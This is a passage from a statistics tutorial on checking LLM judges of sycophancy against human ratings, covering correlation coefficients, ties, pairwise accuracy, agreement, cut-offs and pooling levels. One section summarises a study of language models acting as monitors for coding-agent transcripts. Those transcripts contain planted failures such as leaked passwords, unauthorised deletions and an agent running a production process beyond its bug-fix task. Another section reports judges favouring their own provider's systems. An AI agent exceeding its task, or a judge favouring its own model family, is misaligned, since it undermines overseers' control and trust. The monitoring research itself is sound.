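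Significant results were harder to get when the simulation kept track of raters. On the toxicity data, the number of ratings needed to tell two simulated models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the same 5,000 ratings gave a p-value of 0.045 instead of 0.019. For a smaller difference between the models, 25,000 ratings had seemed enough without tracking raters, but even 50,000 were too few with it.

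Pandita and colleagues conclude that datasets should have more annotators per item (k). The best k did rise for some measures, for example from 40 to 100 for absolute error on DICES. But in a crossed design, k equals the pool size, so the simulation can't show which of the two helped. Random assignment allows a large pool with a small k, and the argument about rater preferences supports only the larger pool.

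The invented study is neither crossed nor batched, so its team would have to adapt the method. One option is the pigeonhole bootstrap, which Homan and colleagues mention as an alternative to their own procedure:

1. Draw 30 raters from the pool at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 prompts in the same way, keeping all five replies to each.
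3. Average the ratings of each reply, counting each rater as many times as they were drawn, and drop the roughly 4% of replies left without a rater.
4. Correlate these averages with the judge's scores, counting each reply as many times as its prompt was drawn.
5. Repeat a few thousand times.

The resampled correlations will centre on about 0.53 rather than 0.60, because drawing the same rater twice adds no new information and so makes the averages noisier than the originals. The team should use the spread of the results as a cautious guide to uncertainty, but not treat 0.53 as a better estimate of the correlation. Any such analysis requires a record of who gave each rating, which many public datasets omit.

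## Choosing a correlation coefficient

The 0.60 in the invented study is a Spearman correlation. Pearson's or Kendall's coefficient would give a different number for the same 300 replies. The choice matters most when scores contain ties or a few extreme values.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's coefficient uses each score's distance from the average. With m for the judge's score and h for the mean human rating,

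Pearson = Σ (m − average m)(h − average h) / √( Σ (m − average m)² × Σ (h − average h)² ).

A reply raises the coefficient when the judge and the raters both score it above average or both score it below average, and replies farther from the averages have more influence.

Spearman's coefficient applies Pearson's formula to ranks. Tied replies each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so two replies tied for the lowest place both get 1.5. Textbooks often give a shortcut based on squared differences in rank, but it is exact only when there are no ties.

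Kendall's coefficient, tau, is based on pairs of replies. A pair is concordant if the judge and the raters both score the same reply higher, and discordant if they disagree about which is higher. Let C and D be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, J the number tied only by the judge, and H the number tied only by the raters. Then

tau-a = (C − D) / (all pairs)

tau-b = (C − D) / √( (C + D + J) × (C + D + H) )

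tau-c = 2(C − D) / ( n² × (v − 1) / v )

where n is the number of replies and v is the number of distinct scores that the judge or the raters used, whichever is smaller. All three are equal when there are no ties. SciPy, a widely used Python library, calculates tau-b by default, so a paper that reports only "Kendall's tau" may well mean tau-b.

Here are eight more invented replies, each with the mean of three ratings:

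| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Mean rating | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 9.0 |

The judge and the raters agree on the order of 15 of the 28 pairs and disagree on 6. The judge ties another 5, and the raters tie the remaining 2.

| Coefficient | All eight replies | Without reply 8 |
|---|---|---|
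| Pearson | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Spearman | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| tau-a | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| tau-b | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| tau-c | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Reply 8 contributes 87% of the numerator in Pearson's formula. Without it, all five coefficients show that the judge can barely order the remaining replies. The rank-based coefficients limit its influence because they use only the fact that reply 8 has the highest judge score, not its five-point lead over the next score.

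That doesn't make 0.93 a mistake, since reply 8 may be the only seriously sycophantic one, and the team may want its judge to spot exactly that kind of reply. But then the evidence that the judge can do so is a single reply, which is visible in a scatter plot but not in the coefficient. The same problem arises when each data point is a whole system. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), a study of machine translation metrics, cites earlier work that found correlations across translation systems to be highly sensitive to outliers.

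Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's coefficient on the same data, so a tau from one study and a Spearman correlation from another aren't directly comparable. For roughly bell-shaped scores without ties, a Spearman correlation of 0.60 corresponds to a tau of about 0.42.

### Why ties cause trouble

Judges usually give whole numbers, while the mean of three ratings from 1 to 10 can take 28 different values. If the judge in the invented study spread its 300 scores evenly over all ten values, it would tie about 10% of the pairs. If it spread them evenly over only four, it would tie about 25%. Tau-a counts tied pairs in the denominator but not in the numerator, so even a judge that never put two replies in the wrong order could reach only about 0.90 with ten values, or 0.75 with four.

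Tau-b adjusts for ties by shrinking the denominator, but it can still fall below 1 when the judge uses a coarser scale than the raters. Suppose a judge gives only pass or fail and splits the items exactly at the raters' median. Tau-b is then about 0.71, because the raters make distinctions that the judge's two values can't capture. Tau-c is 1, because it adjusts for the number of values on the coarser scale.

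The adjustment in tau-b can also reward a judge for discarding information. Suppose the judge gave the first seven replies above the same score and singled out only reply 8:

| Judge's scores | tau-a | tau-b | tau-c |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Only reply 8 singled out | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Among the first seven replies, the original judge ordered eight pairs correctly and six incorrectly, which is slightly better than guessing. Giving all seven replies the same score lowers C − D from 9 to 7, but it also lowers the denominator of tau-b from 24.5 to 13.5, so tau-b rises from 0.37 to 0.52. Spearman's coefficient rises too, from 0.44 to 0.58. A team comparing two judges should therefore check how often each one gives tied scores before concluding that the judge with the higher coefficient is better.

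If a judge gives every reply the same score, tau-b has a denominator of zero and is undefined. This can easily happen when a study calculates tau separately for small groups, such as the five replies to one prompt, and averages the results. If the software skips undefined groups, giving constant scores wherever a metric would otherwise do badly raises its average. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes this loophole in the evaluation of translation metrics.

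A team can avoid some ties by averaging the judge's scores over several runs. Ties also affect p-values. In an example from SciPy's documentation, with seven pairs of measurements and some ties, the usual approximation gives p = 0.091. A permutation test, which compares the observed tau with its value under every possible pairing of the measurements, gives 0.122.

### Pairwise accuracy and tie calibration

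Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do. Without ties, it is Kendall's tau on a different scale:

pairwise accuracy = C / (C + D) = (tau + 1) / 2.

A tau of 0 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 50%, and the tau of 0.42 mentioned above corresponds to 71%. The percentage is easier to explain to people who don't work with correlations, but it contains no extra information.

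The two measures differ when there are ties, and researchers have to decide whether a tie can count as correct. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) uses a common definition that leaves out pairs tied by the human raters. This makes sense for comparing whole systems, whose average scores rarely tie, but less sense for single translations, because many good ones contain no errors and a metric should score them equally.

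Deutsch and colleagues therefore give credit for ties that the metric and the raters share:

tie-aware accuracy = (C + pairs tied by both) / (all pairs).

They illustrate the difference with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which reproduces all six tied pairs but reverses the order of the last two translations. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which reverses no pairs but breaks all six ties.

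| Metric's scores | tau-a | tau-b | tau-c | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Tau-a and tau-c prefer the metric that invents six differences to the one that makes a single mistake, and tau-b hardly separates them.

Tie-aware accuracy would be unfair to metrics with many decimal places, because they almost never produce an exact tie. Tie calibration addresses this by treating two metric scores as tied if they differ by no more than a margin. It tries different margins and keeps the one with the highest tie-aware accuracy on the data. For the metric with scores from 0 to 5, a margin of 1 turns five pairs into ties. Three of those ties are correct and two are not, so accuracy rises from 9/15 to 10/15.

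The procedure applies one margin to the whole scale, although a one-point gap may matter more at the top than at the bottom. It can also treat scores of 3 and 4 as tied, and 4 and 5 as tied, but not 3 and 5. Finding the margin requires human ratings, and a margin fitted to one collection may not suit another. Shayegh and colleagues cite research that found such approaches unreliable, and they avoid the issue by comparing only whole systems.

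Tie-aware accuracy also has no fixed value for a useless metric. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports results for English-to-German translations from 2024. A metric that saw only the source text, and so gave every translation of it the same score, had an accuracy of 0.429, which must be roughly the share of pairs that the human raters tied. BLEU, an old metric that counts words shared with a reference translation, reached 0.431, and the best metric reached 0.542. BLEU was therefore almost no better than the source-only metric, but someone who read these figures as ordinary accuracies would think BLEU mediocre and the best metric only slightly better.

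For the sycophancy team, ties cause the opposite problem. The mean of three ratings changes by 0.33 if one rater gives one more point, so exact ties between human means are rare and largely accidental. Tie-aware accuracy would mark the judge wrong for giving 3 to two replies with means of 2.7 and 2.3, although the raters hardly distinguish them. Calibration doesn't help, because it can add ties only to the judge's scores. The team would do better to choose a minimum difference in human means in advance, leave out pairs below it, and report how many pairs remain.

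### Soft pairwise accuracy

System-level pairwise accuracy seems the natural measure when people use a metric to choose between systems, though it gives a negligible difference the same weight as a clear one. If people rate two models almost equally, a few different replies could reverse their order in the human ratings and make the metric's correct ranking count as an error.

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy to correct this. It compares how confidently the human ratings and the metric separate two systems:

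soft pairwise accuracy = average over pairs of systems of ( 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)| ).

Each p is a one-sided p-value from a permutation test. For two models in the invented study, the steps would be:

1. Calculate the difference between the models' average scores over the 60 prompts.
2. For each prompt, randomly swap or keep the labels showing which model wrote which reply, then recalculate the difference.
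3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

A p near 0 means strong evidence that the first model in the pair scores higher, a p near 1 means strong evidence for the second, and 0.5 means no evidence either way. Suppose the judge's p is 0.01 and a trivial change in the human ratings moves the human p from 0.45 to 0.55. The judge and the humans now favour different models, so ordinary accuracy for that pair falls from 1 to 0, while soft accuracy falls from 0.56 to 0.46. Averaged over the ten pairs that five models form, ordinary accuracy falls by 0.10 and soft accuracy by 0.01.

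Thompson and colleagues compared soft accuracy with ordinary accuracy on six sets of translations from 2022 and 2023. When they removed some of the systems, rankings of metrics by soft accuracy changed less than rankings by ordinary accuracy. Soft accuracy also separated metrics that ordinary accuracy tied. On one set with 14 systems, ordinary accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 distinct values, including a five-way tie, while soft accuracy gave each metric a different value. Across the six sets, using soft accuracy increased the number of significant differences between metrics by 31% on average.

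These results show that soft accuracy is more stable and more sensitive, but not that it ranks metrics more correctly, because nobody knows the correct ranking. A ranking can be perfectly stable without being correct, as it would be if metrics were ranked alphabetically. The argument about negligible differences is better because it doesn't depend on the data.

The measure's value also depends on which systems a study includes. Shayegh and colleagues split translation errors into meaning errors and fluency errors. In five datasets, the overall human ranking agreed with the ranking by meaning on 96% of system pairs and with the ranking by fluency on 76%. They attribute part of this to the choice of systems, which differed more in meaning errors than in fluency errors. A metric that ignored fluency would therefore have done well. If the five models in the invented study differed mainly in how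 often they accept false claims, a judge that overlooked flattery could score high on either ordinary or soft pairwise accuracy.

### Correlating differences

Coefficients based on counting pairs discard the size of each difference. Pearson's coefficient keeps this information, but calculating the coefficient across all items mixes differences between replies with differences between prompts. Calculating it separately for each prompt avoids this but leaves only a few scores per calculation. If four of five replies get the same rating and the fifth is rated slightly lower, that rating becomes an outlier that determines the coefficient.

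Pairwise difference Pearson, which Dilanni and Deutsch introduced in September 2025, is meant to avoid both problems. For each pair of outputs for the same prompt, it calculates the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores. It then computes one Pearson correlation over the differences from all prompts, entering each pair in both directions so that the order of the systems doesn't affect the result. In the invented study, this would use 600 pairs of replies. When every prompt has the same number of replies, the result equals the ordinary Pearson correlation after subtracting each prompt's average from its scores.

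The researchers tested pairwise differences on metrics that lacked essential information. A metric given only the source text ranked 13th of 26 by ordinary Pearson correlation, ahead of BLEU, because some texts are harder to translate than others. It scored zero by pairwise differences. Another metric used the translation but not the source, so it could detect clumsy language but not check the meaning. It ranked 6th by tie-aware accuracy and 16th by pairwise differences.

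When two extra rounds of English-to-German human ratings were scored as if they were metrics, pairwise differences ranked them first and second, while tie-aware accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. This result favours pairwise differences, the new measure, only if human ratings should rank above the metrics. But a good metric can predict a panel's ratings better than another noisy rater can.

In a further test, the researchers built artificial metrics that each detected one type of error perfectly. A metric's result correlated more strongly with how serious human raters considered that type of error under pairwise differences (Spearman 0.74) than under tie-aware accuracy (0.30). It correlated more strongly with how common the errors were under tie-aware accuracy (0.66) than under pairwise differences (0.40). So pairwise differences suit a team that cares most about serious cases, and tie-aware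 accuracy suits one that wants to order ordinary replies correctly. However, pairwise differences share Pearson's sensitivity to extreme scores. In simulations, one such score damaged them more than it damaged tie-aware accuracy.

### What translation researchers use

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared metrics with human ratings since 2007, and its organisers have changed coefficients several times. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round used soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems and tie-aware accuracy with calibration for single translations. The first task listed in the 2026 programme (WMT, 2026) is to mark the errors within each translation. The output is a set of marked passages, not a score, so a correlation isn't the natural measure.

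Lavie and colleagues also recalculated the 2025 results for whole systems with ordinary pairwise accuracy. No metric's average changed by more than 0.033, and the rankings were very similar. But soft accuracy divided the metrics into 20 statistically separate groups, compared with 10 for ordinary accuracy. Soft accuracy is therefore more useful to a team choosing among dozens of judges than to a team validating one, which would probably reach the same conclusion with either measure.

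The difference between ranking systems and ranking single outputs mattered far more. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, shared first place for whole systems with an average soft accuracy of 0.849, but was in the 18th group for single translations with a tie-aware accuracy of 0.489. chrF, which counts sequences of characters shared with a reference, was in the fourth group for systems and the second for single translations. The organisers call for further analysis of why simple metrics did so well, but the reversal is clear enough that neither result should be used as a substitute for the other.

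### Association and agreement

Every coefficient so far measures association, not agreement, which would require the scores to be the same. Here are ten invented replies for which the judge is always two points too severe, meaning that it sees more sycophancy than the raters do:

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
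| Judge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Pearson, Spearman and tau-b are all exactly 1. But if a score of 7 or more counts as sycophantic, 20% of the replies are sycophantic by the raters' scores and 60% are by the judge's scores.

The simplest statistic that detects this is the mean difference, the average of the judge's score minus the human score, which is 2 here. It should keep its sign, which shows whether the judge is more severe (positive) or more lenient (negative) than the human raters. The average absolute error drops the sign, so it measures the size of the errors but not which way they will move the reported rate.

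A mean difference of zero isn't enough either, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Limits of agreement describe the spread:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the differences).

If the differences are roughly bell-shaped, about 95% of them fall between the limits. For the eight replies used earlier, the mean difference is 0.25 and the limits are about −1.5 and 2.0. The judge is nearly right on average, but it may be two points too harsh on a particular reply. Noise in the human ratings also widens the limits, so they overestimate the judge's own errors.

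Plotting the difference between each automated score and human rating against their average can show that a judge rarely uses the ends of the scale. Such a judge scores mild replies too high and serious ones too low, which can leave the mean difference at zero and the ranking unchanged. Even then, it would score almost no replies above a cut-off of 9.

#### Apollo Research's comparison of judges

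Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how much capable judges differ in severity. Sixteen language models scored 2,904 transcripts of AI coding sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm). The researchers had inserted failures such as leaked passwords or unauthorised deletions into real sessions. They used Spearman's coefficient to measure how well each model ranked the transcripts, which matters to users who want to find the worst 50. They also used average absolute error to measure how far the scores themselves were off, which matters to users who want every score above 8 to trigger a review.

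The reference scores came from several language models working in stages, with access to details of the inserted failures. The team adjusted this process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 hand-checked cases. The results are therefore good evidence that judges differ, but weaker evidence about which judges people would agree with.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best ranking of any single judge, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. GPT-5.5 ranked the transcripts slightly less well and had about the same average error. Yet the two gave very different scores in both of the examples that Apollo describes:

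| What the agent did | Reference | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a full production process when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Saved a website token that is public by design | 2 | 3 | 7 |

With a cut-off of 7, Opus 4.8 would miss the serious case, and GPT-5.5 would catch it but also flag the harmless one. The similar correlations and average errors don't reveal this difference.

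Running the same judge again helps little, because averaging removes random variation but not consistent harshness. Averaging different models worked better, since their biases partly offset each other. Combining GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 gave a correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85 points. Apollo Research chose the best combinations on the same transcripts it used to score them, so those figures are somewhat better than they would be on new transcripts.

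Another remedy is to subtract a judge's mean difference from its scores, but the right adjustment may vary with the behaviour. A single judge's average error differed by up to about 0.9 points between types of failure, so an adjustment the sycophancy team calculates for flattery may not suit replies that give in to false claims.

#### Comparing averages alone

The opposite mistake is to compare average scores and ignore association. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compares average human scores for telephone assistants with the averages from two judges. On safety with irreversible actions, the human annotator gave one set of telecom calls an average of 0.98, while GPT-4.1's average, calculated from the published ratio, was about 0.18, a serious disagreement. The averages were much closer on how efficiently the assistant used its turns, but that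 doesn't show that the judge and the annotator rated the same calls as efficient. A judge that gave every call the human average would match that average exactly but would be useless for choosing calls to review.

### Errors at a cut-off

When a study reports the share of replies above a cut-off, only errors that move a reply across the cut-off can change the result. Sensitivity and specificity measure these errors directly. In the example with ten replies, the judge flags both of the replies that people rate 7 or more, so its sensitivity is 100%. It leaves only four of the other eight unflagged, so its specificity is 50%. Raising the judge's cut-off to 9 would make both 100%, because the judge ranks the replies in the same order as people do but scores them too high.

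The eight replies with a Spearman correlation of 0.44 show the reverse. The judge often puts the first seven in the wrong order, but it scores them all below the cut-off of 7 and scores reply 8 above it. Every decision matches the raters', although the sensitivity estimate again depends on one reply.

Lavie and colleagues tested how well different metrics could detect catastrophic translations, which people had scored below 10 out of 100. For each metric, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1. On translations into Serbian, where some systems had used the wrong script, a second human rater reached an F1 of 86% and the best metric reached 74%. A metric based on OpenAI's o3 reached only 23%, although its average soft accuracy across 14 language pairs was 0.833, among the highest. The metrics' F1 scores are all inflated because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same data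 they tested on.

F1 can also hide a lack of specificity. On translations into Egyptian Arabic, a metric that was not given the translation had an F1 of 76%, as did many other metrics. When bad cases are common, flagging every case gives a decent F1 but a specificity of zero, so reporting specificity makes the failure obvious.

Noise in the ratings also affects the reference rate. Suppose the replies' true values in the invented study were normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 2.3% would be at 7 or above. The mean of three ratings has a reliability of 0.67, so it varies more than the true values do, and about 5.1% of the means would be at 7 or above. A perfect judge would then appear to miss more than half of the sycophantic replies. The team could reduce the problem by collecting more ratings for replies near or above the cut-off, provided it chose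 some of the replies for re-rating without looking at their first ratings and weighted the results to match the full sample.

### Matching the statistic to the claim

| Claim | Main statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge orders items as people do | Spearman or tau-b | The share of tied pairs and a scatter plot |
| The judge ranks models as people do | Pairwise accuracy, preferably soft | The number of models and both rankings |
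| The judge estimates the rate of bad behaviour correctly | Sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off | The mean difference and the rate according to each |
| The judge can replace a human rater | Average absolute error for scores, or chance-corrected agreement for labels | The same statistic for a human rater, and limits of agreement |

Spearman is a reasonable default for ordering items because most readers know it and one extreme reply can't dominate it. Tau-b is a good alternative when readers want a result in terms of pairs. Pearson is better when the size of differences matters and a scatter plot shows no isolated points. Of the three, only Pearson has an exact correction for rater noise. If the judge will compare replies to the same prompt, correlating pairwise differences is closer to the task than a correlation that pools prompts and models.

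For the eight replies above, a team that hadn't chosen its coefficient in advance could report a correlation as low as 0.32 or as high as 0.93 without any arithmetic errors.

To show that a judge can replace a rater, the team has to compare both with the same target. If that target is the mean of three ratings, a rater who supplied one of them has an unfair advantage, because their own score pulls the mean towards them. The team can instead leave out one rater at a time and measure how far both that rater and the judge are from the mean of the other two.

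## Correlation across replies, within prompts and across models

The 0.60 in the invented study comes from a single calculation over all 300 replies. The team could also correlate the scores within each prompt, within each model, or across the five model averages. These correlations measure different things and can have opposite signs.

Here are nine more invented replies, from three models that each answered three prompts. In prompt 1 the user wants a sum checked, in prompt 2 they want comments on a business plan, and in prompt 3 they beg for praise of a poem.

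| Prompt | A: raters | A: judge | B: raters | B: judge | C: raters | C: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

| Correlation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled over all replies | 0.80 | Which replies in a mixed pile are most sycophantic? |
| Within each prompt, then averaged | −1 | Which of several replies to the same prompt is most sycophantic? |
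| Within each model, then averaged | 1 | Which of one model's replies are most sycophantic? |
| Over the model averages | −1 | Which model is most sycophantic? |

The judge's scores reflect which prompts draw out sycophancy, but on every prompt the highest score goes to the reply that people find least sycophantic. A team that reported only the 0.80 and then used the judge to choose a model would choose the worst model.

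In the numerator of Pearson's formula, differences between the prompts' averages contribute 54 and differences between replies to the same prompt contribute −6, for a total of 48. The denominator is 60, so the correlation is 48/60, or 0.80. Differences between prompts dominate the result because they account for 90% of the variance in both sets of scores.

Pooling can also make a good judge look bad. If the judge scored the replies to prompt 1 as 7, 8 and 9, those to prompt 2 as 4, 5 and 6, and those to prompt 3 as 1, 2 and 3, every within-prompt correlation would be 1, but the pooled correlation would be −0.80.

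Published labels don't always show which version a study used. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) uses "summary-level" for the average of the correlations within each source document, and notes that other researchers pool all the summaries. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) calls the same kind of average "sample-level". But *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses "item-level" for a pooled correlation.

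A within-prompt correlation also needs a separate noise ceiling, because removing the differences between prompts removes real variance but no rater noise. Suppose half of the real variance in the invented study lies between prompts. Within prompts, single-rater reliability would be 20/(20 + 60), or 0.25, instead of 0.40. The ceiling for a mean of three ratings would be 0.71 instead of 0.82. A within-prompt correlation of 0.50 would be nearly as close to its ceiling as the pooled 0.60.

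### Why averaging usually raises the correlation

Model-level correlations are usually higher than item-level ones because many errors on single replies cancel out in each model's average. In the invented study, that average covers 60 replies and 180 ratings, so one harsh rater or one misread reply hardly changes it. Differences between prompts cancel too, because every model answered the same prompts.

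To estimate the size of the effect, suppose a single rating has a variance of 100, of which 40 is real and 60 is rater noise. Suppose the real variance consists of 20 from prompts, 5 from models and 15 from how particular models handle particular prompts. If the judge's score is the true value plus an error, a correlation of 0.60 with the mean of three ratings, treated as a Pearson correlation, implies an error variance of about 34.

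| Source of variance | Single replies: raters | Single replies: judge | Model averages: raters | Model averages: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Models | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model on a particular prompt | 15 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rater noise or judge error | 20 | 34 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Total | 60 | 74 | 5.58 | 5.82 |

For single replies, the expected correlation is 40/√(60 × 74), or 0.60. For model averages, it is 5.25/√(5.58 × 5.82), or 0.92.

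This rise depends on the judge's errors being unrelated to which model wrote the reply. Suppose 5 of the 34 comes from consistent preferences for certain models, such as leniency towards the judge's own model family. Averaging over replies doesn't shrink that part, so the expected model-level correlation would be only 0.68. The item-level correlation would still be 0.60, so it wouldn't show the problem.

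Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that judges with low agreement with human votes on single comparisons can rank systems well or badly. Five judges chose between replies in 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Each comparison had one user's vote. Every judge's Cohen's kappa with those votes was 0.30 or lower, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the nine systems much as the voters did, each with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. GPT-6 Luna, with a kappa of 0.05, reached a tau of only 0.17. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did, and averaging over comparisons does not remove that kind of error.

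The correlation across models also depends on which replies go into the averages. In the psychometric study of 25 models, people rated 300 samples of the models' behaviour. Across single samples, the correlation between the judges' and the raters' scores ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. For guardedness, the correlation across model averages was 0.78 when the judges' averages covered the same 300 samples, but 0.63 when they covered all 2,500.

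Part of that gap probably comes from chance that affected both averages. Each model had only about 12 rated samples, so if those happened to be unusually guarded, its human and judge averages would both rise. The researchers also chose the 300 samples to cover a wide range of judge scores. The 0.63 figure is more relevant for ranking models by their judge scores on the full set.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) recommends scoring every available output with the metric, even when people have rated only some of them. This narrowed confidence intervals for the model-level correlation by an average of 51% on one dataset and 16% on another. The remaining uncertainty came largely from the human ratings, which extra metric scores can't improve.

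### The number of models is the sample size

With five models, a model-level correlation has only five data points, and the models can be ranked in 120 orders. A judge that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the human order and the same chance of exactly reversing it, so a perfect match has a two-sided p of 2/120, or about 0.017. Four other orders differ from the human one by a single swap of neighbouring models, so if the judge's ranking contains one such swap, p rises to 10/120, or about 0.083.

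| Models | Pairs | Two-sided p for a perfect ranking | Most reversed pairs with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.083 | Not possible |
| 5 | 10 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.00005 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0000006 | 11 |

A test on five models can therefore fail to reach significance because two nearly equal models swapped ranks. Collecting more replies would make each average more precise, but adding three models would make the result much less sensitive to such a swap.

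Some recent studies include many more systems. *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 system configurations that continue a children's story with a picture, a narration and a line of speech. Twenty-four people rated outputs for ten story transitions. The researchers compared each configuration's average human rating with its average score from three judges on all 900 transitions in the benchmark. The Spearman correlations were 0.72 for speech, 0.86 for text, 0.88 for images and 0.88 for the three together. The correlation for the average of these four scores was 0.945.

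Chance can't plausibly explain correlations this high, but the 32 configurations are not independent. They combine 13 main models with different picture and speech generators, and four of them use GPT-5.4 to write the narration. For text, the effective sample size is probably closer to 13 than to 32. A sycophancy study has the same problem because three of its five models are versions from one family.

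#### Looking for bias with few models

Han and Kim tested whether their rankings could reveal systematic bias. They simulated judges that matched the real ones in tie rate and in agreement on single comparisons, but made errors at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the simulated range, so with nine systems, the ranking alone couldn't distinguish bias from random error.

Han and Kim compared how often each judge and the voters favoured each provider's systems. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own providers' systems more often than the voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its own provider's systems less often.

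The sycophancy team can do something similar with all 300 replies by calculating the judge's mean difference from the raters separately for each model. Under the variances assumed above, and with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the replies' true values, each mean difference would have a standard error of about 0.2 points. The team would probably notice if the judge were a full point more lenient towards one model than towards the others.

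### How the range of scores changes a correlation

A correlation depends on how much the items differ as well as on how accurate the judge is. If a team selects more varied replies, the real variance grows while the judge's errors and the rater noise stay about the same size. The table uses the error variances from above:

| Real variance between replies | Correlation with the mean of three ratings | After correction for rater noise |
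|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 40 (the invented study) | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 120 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The judge's errors are the same size in every row. Correcting for rater noise doesn't make the correlations equal across rows, because the judge's errors also lower the correlation less when replies differ more.

Researchers can widen the range by choosing items from across the scale, as Anthropic did for Bloom, or by including deliberately extreme ones. The psychometric study reports that its agreement statistics benefit from a widened range and apply only to the chosen subset. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), by contrast, the judge and human experts both gave scores near the top of the scale, which left little variance for a rank correlation.

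A team can reasonably include extreme items, because it needs some clearly sycophantic replies to find out whether its judge recognises them. But the resulting correlation doesn't apply to ordinary use, where such replies may be rare. A study should report how it chose its items and the standard deviation of the human ratings. If it oversampled some kinds of reply, it can also report a correlation weighted to match ordinary use.

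#### Outlying models

The range of models has the same effect. The standard demonstration is from 2020, before language models became common as judges. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, re-examined the translation metrics from the 2019 round of WMT. They recalculated each metric's Pearson correlation with human ratings after removing systems whose quality was far from the rest:

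| Translation | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to Russian | YiSi-2 | −0.77 | 0.13 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

Two of the 22 English to German systems were outliers. YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text, gave the worst system a low score but couldn't rank the others. Its correlation of 0.92 was therefore evidence of little more than the ability to spot one bad system.

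An outlier can also lower the correlation. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English-to-Russian system, which turned a weak positive correlation into a strongly negative one. Most metrics also overrated an outlier among the systems translating from Gujarati. Excluding such a system raises the correlation by hiding the metric's worst error, so Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the correlation computed without outliers.

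They identified outliers from the human scores alone:

distance = (system's score − median score) / (1.483 × median absolute deviation from the median)

They removed a system if this distance was above 2.5 or below −2.5. The median is a better reference point than the mean here because an extreme system hardly moves it. Using only human scores prevents researchers from discarding systems just because the metric got them wrong.

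### All models or only closely matched ones

Researchers disagree about whether a validation study should use every available model or only models of similar quality. Those who favor similar models argue that people usually need a metric to tell whether a new version is slightly better than the last, and seldom need one to separate a very good model from a very bad one.

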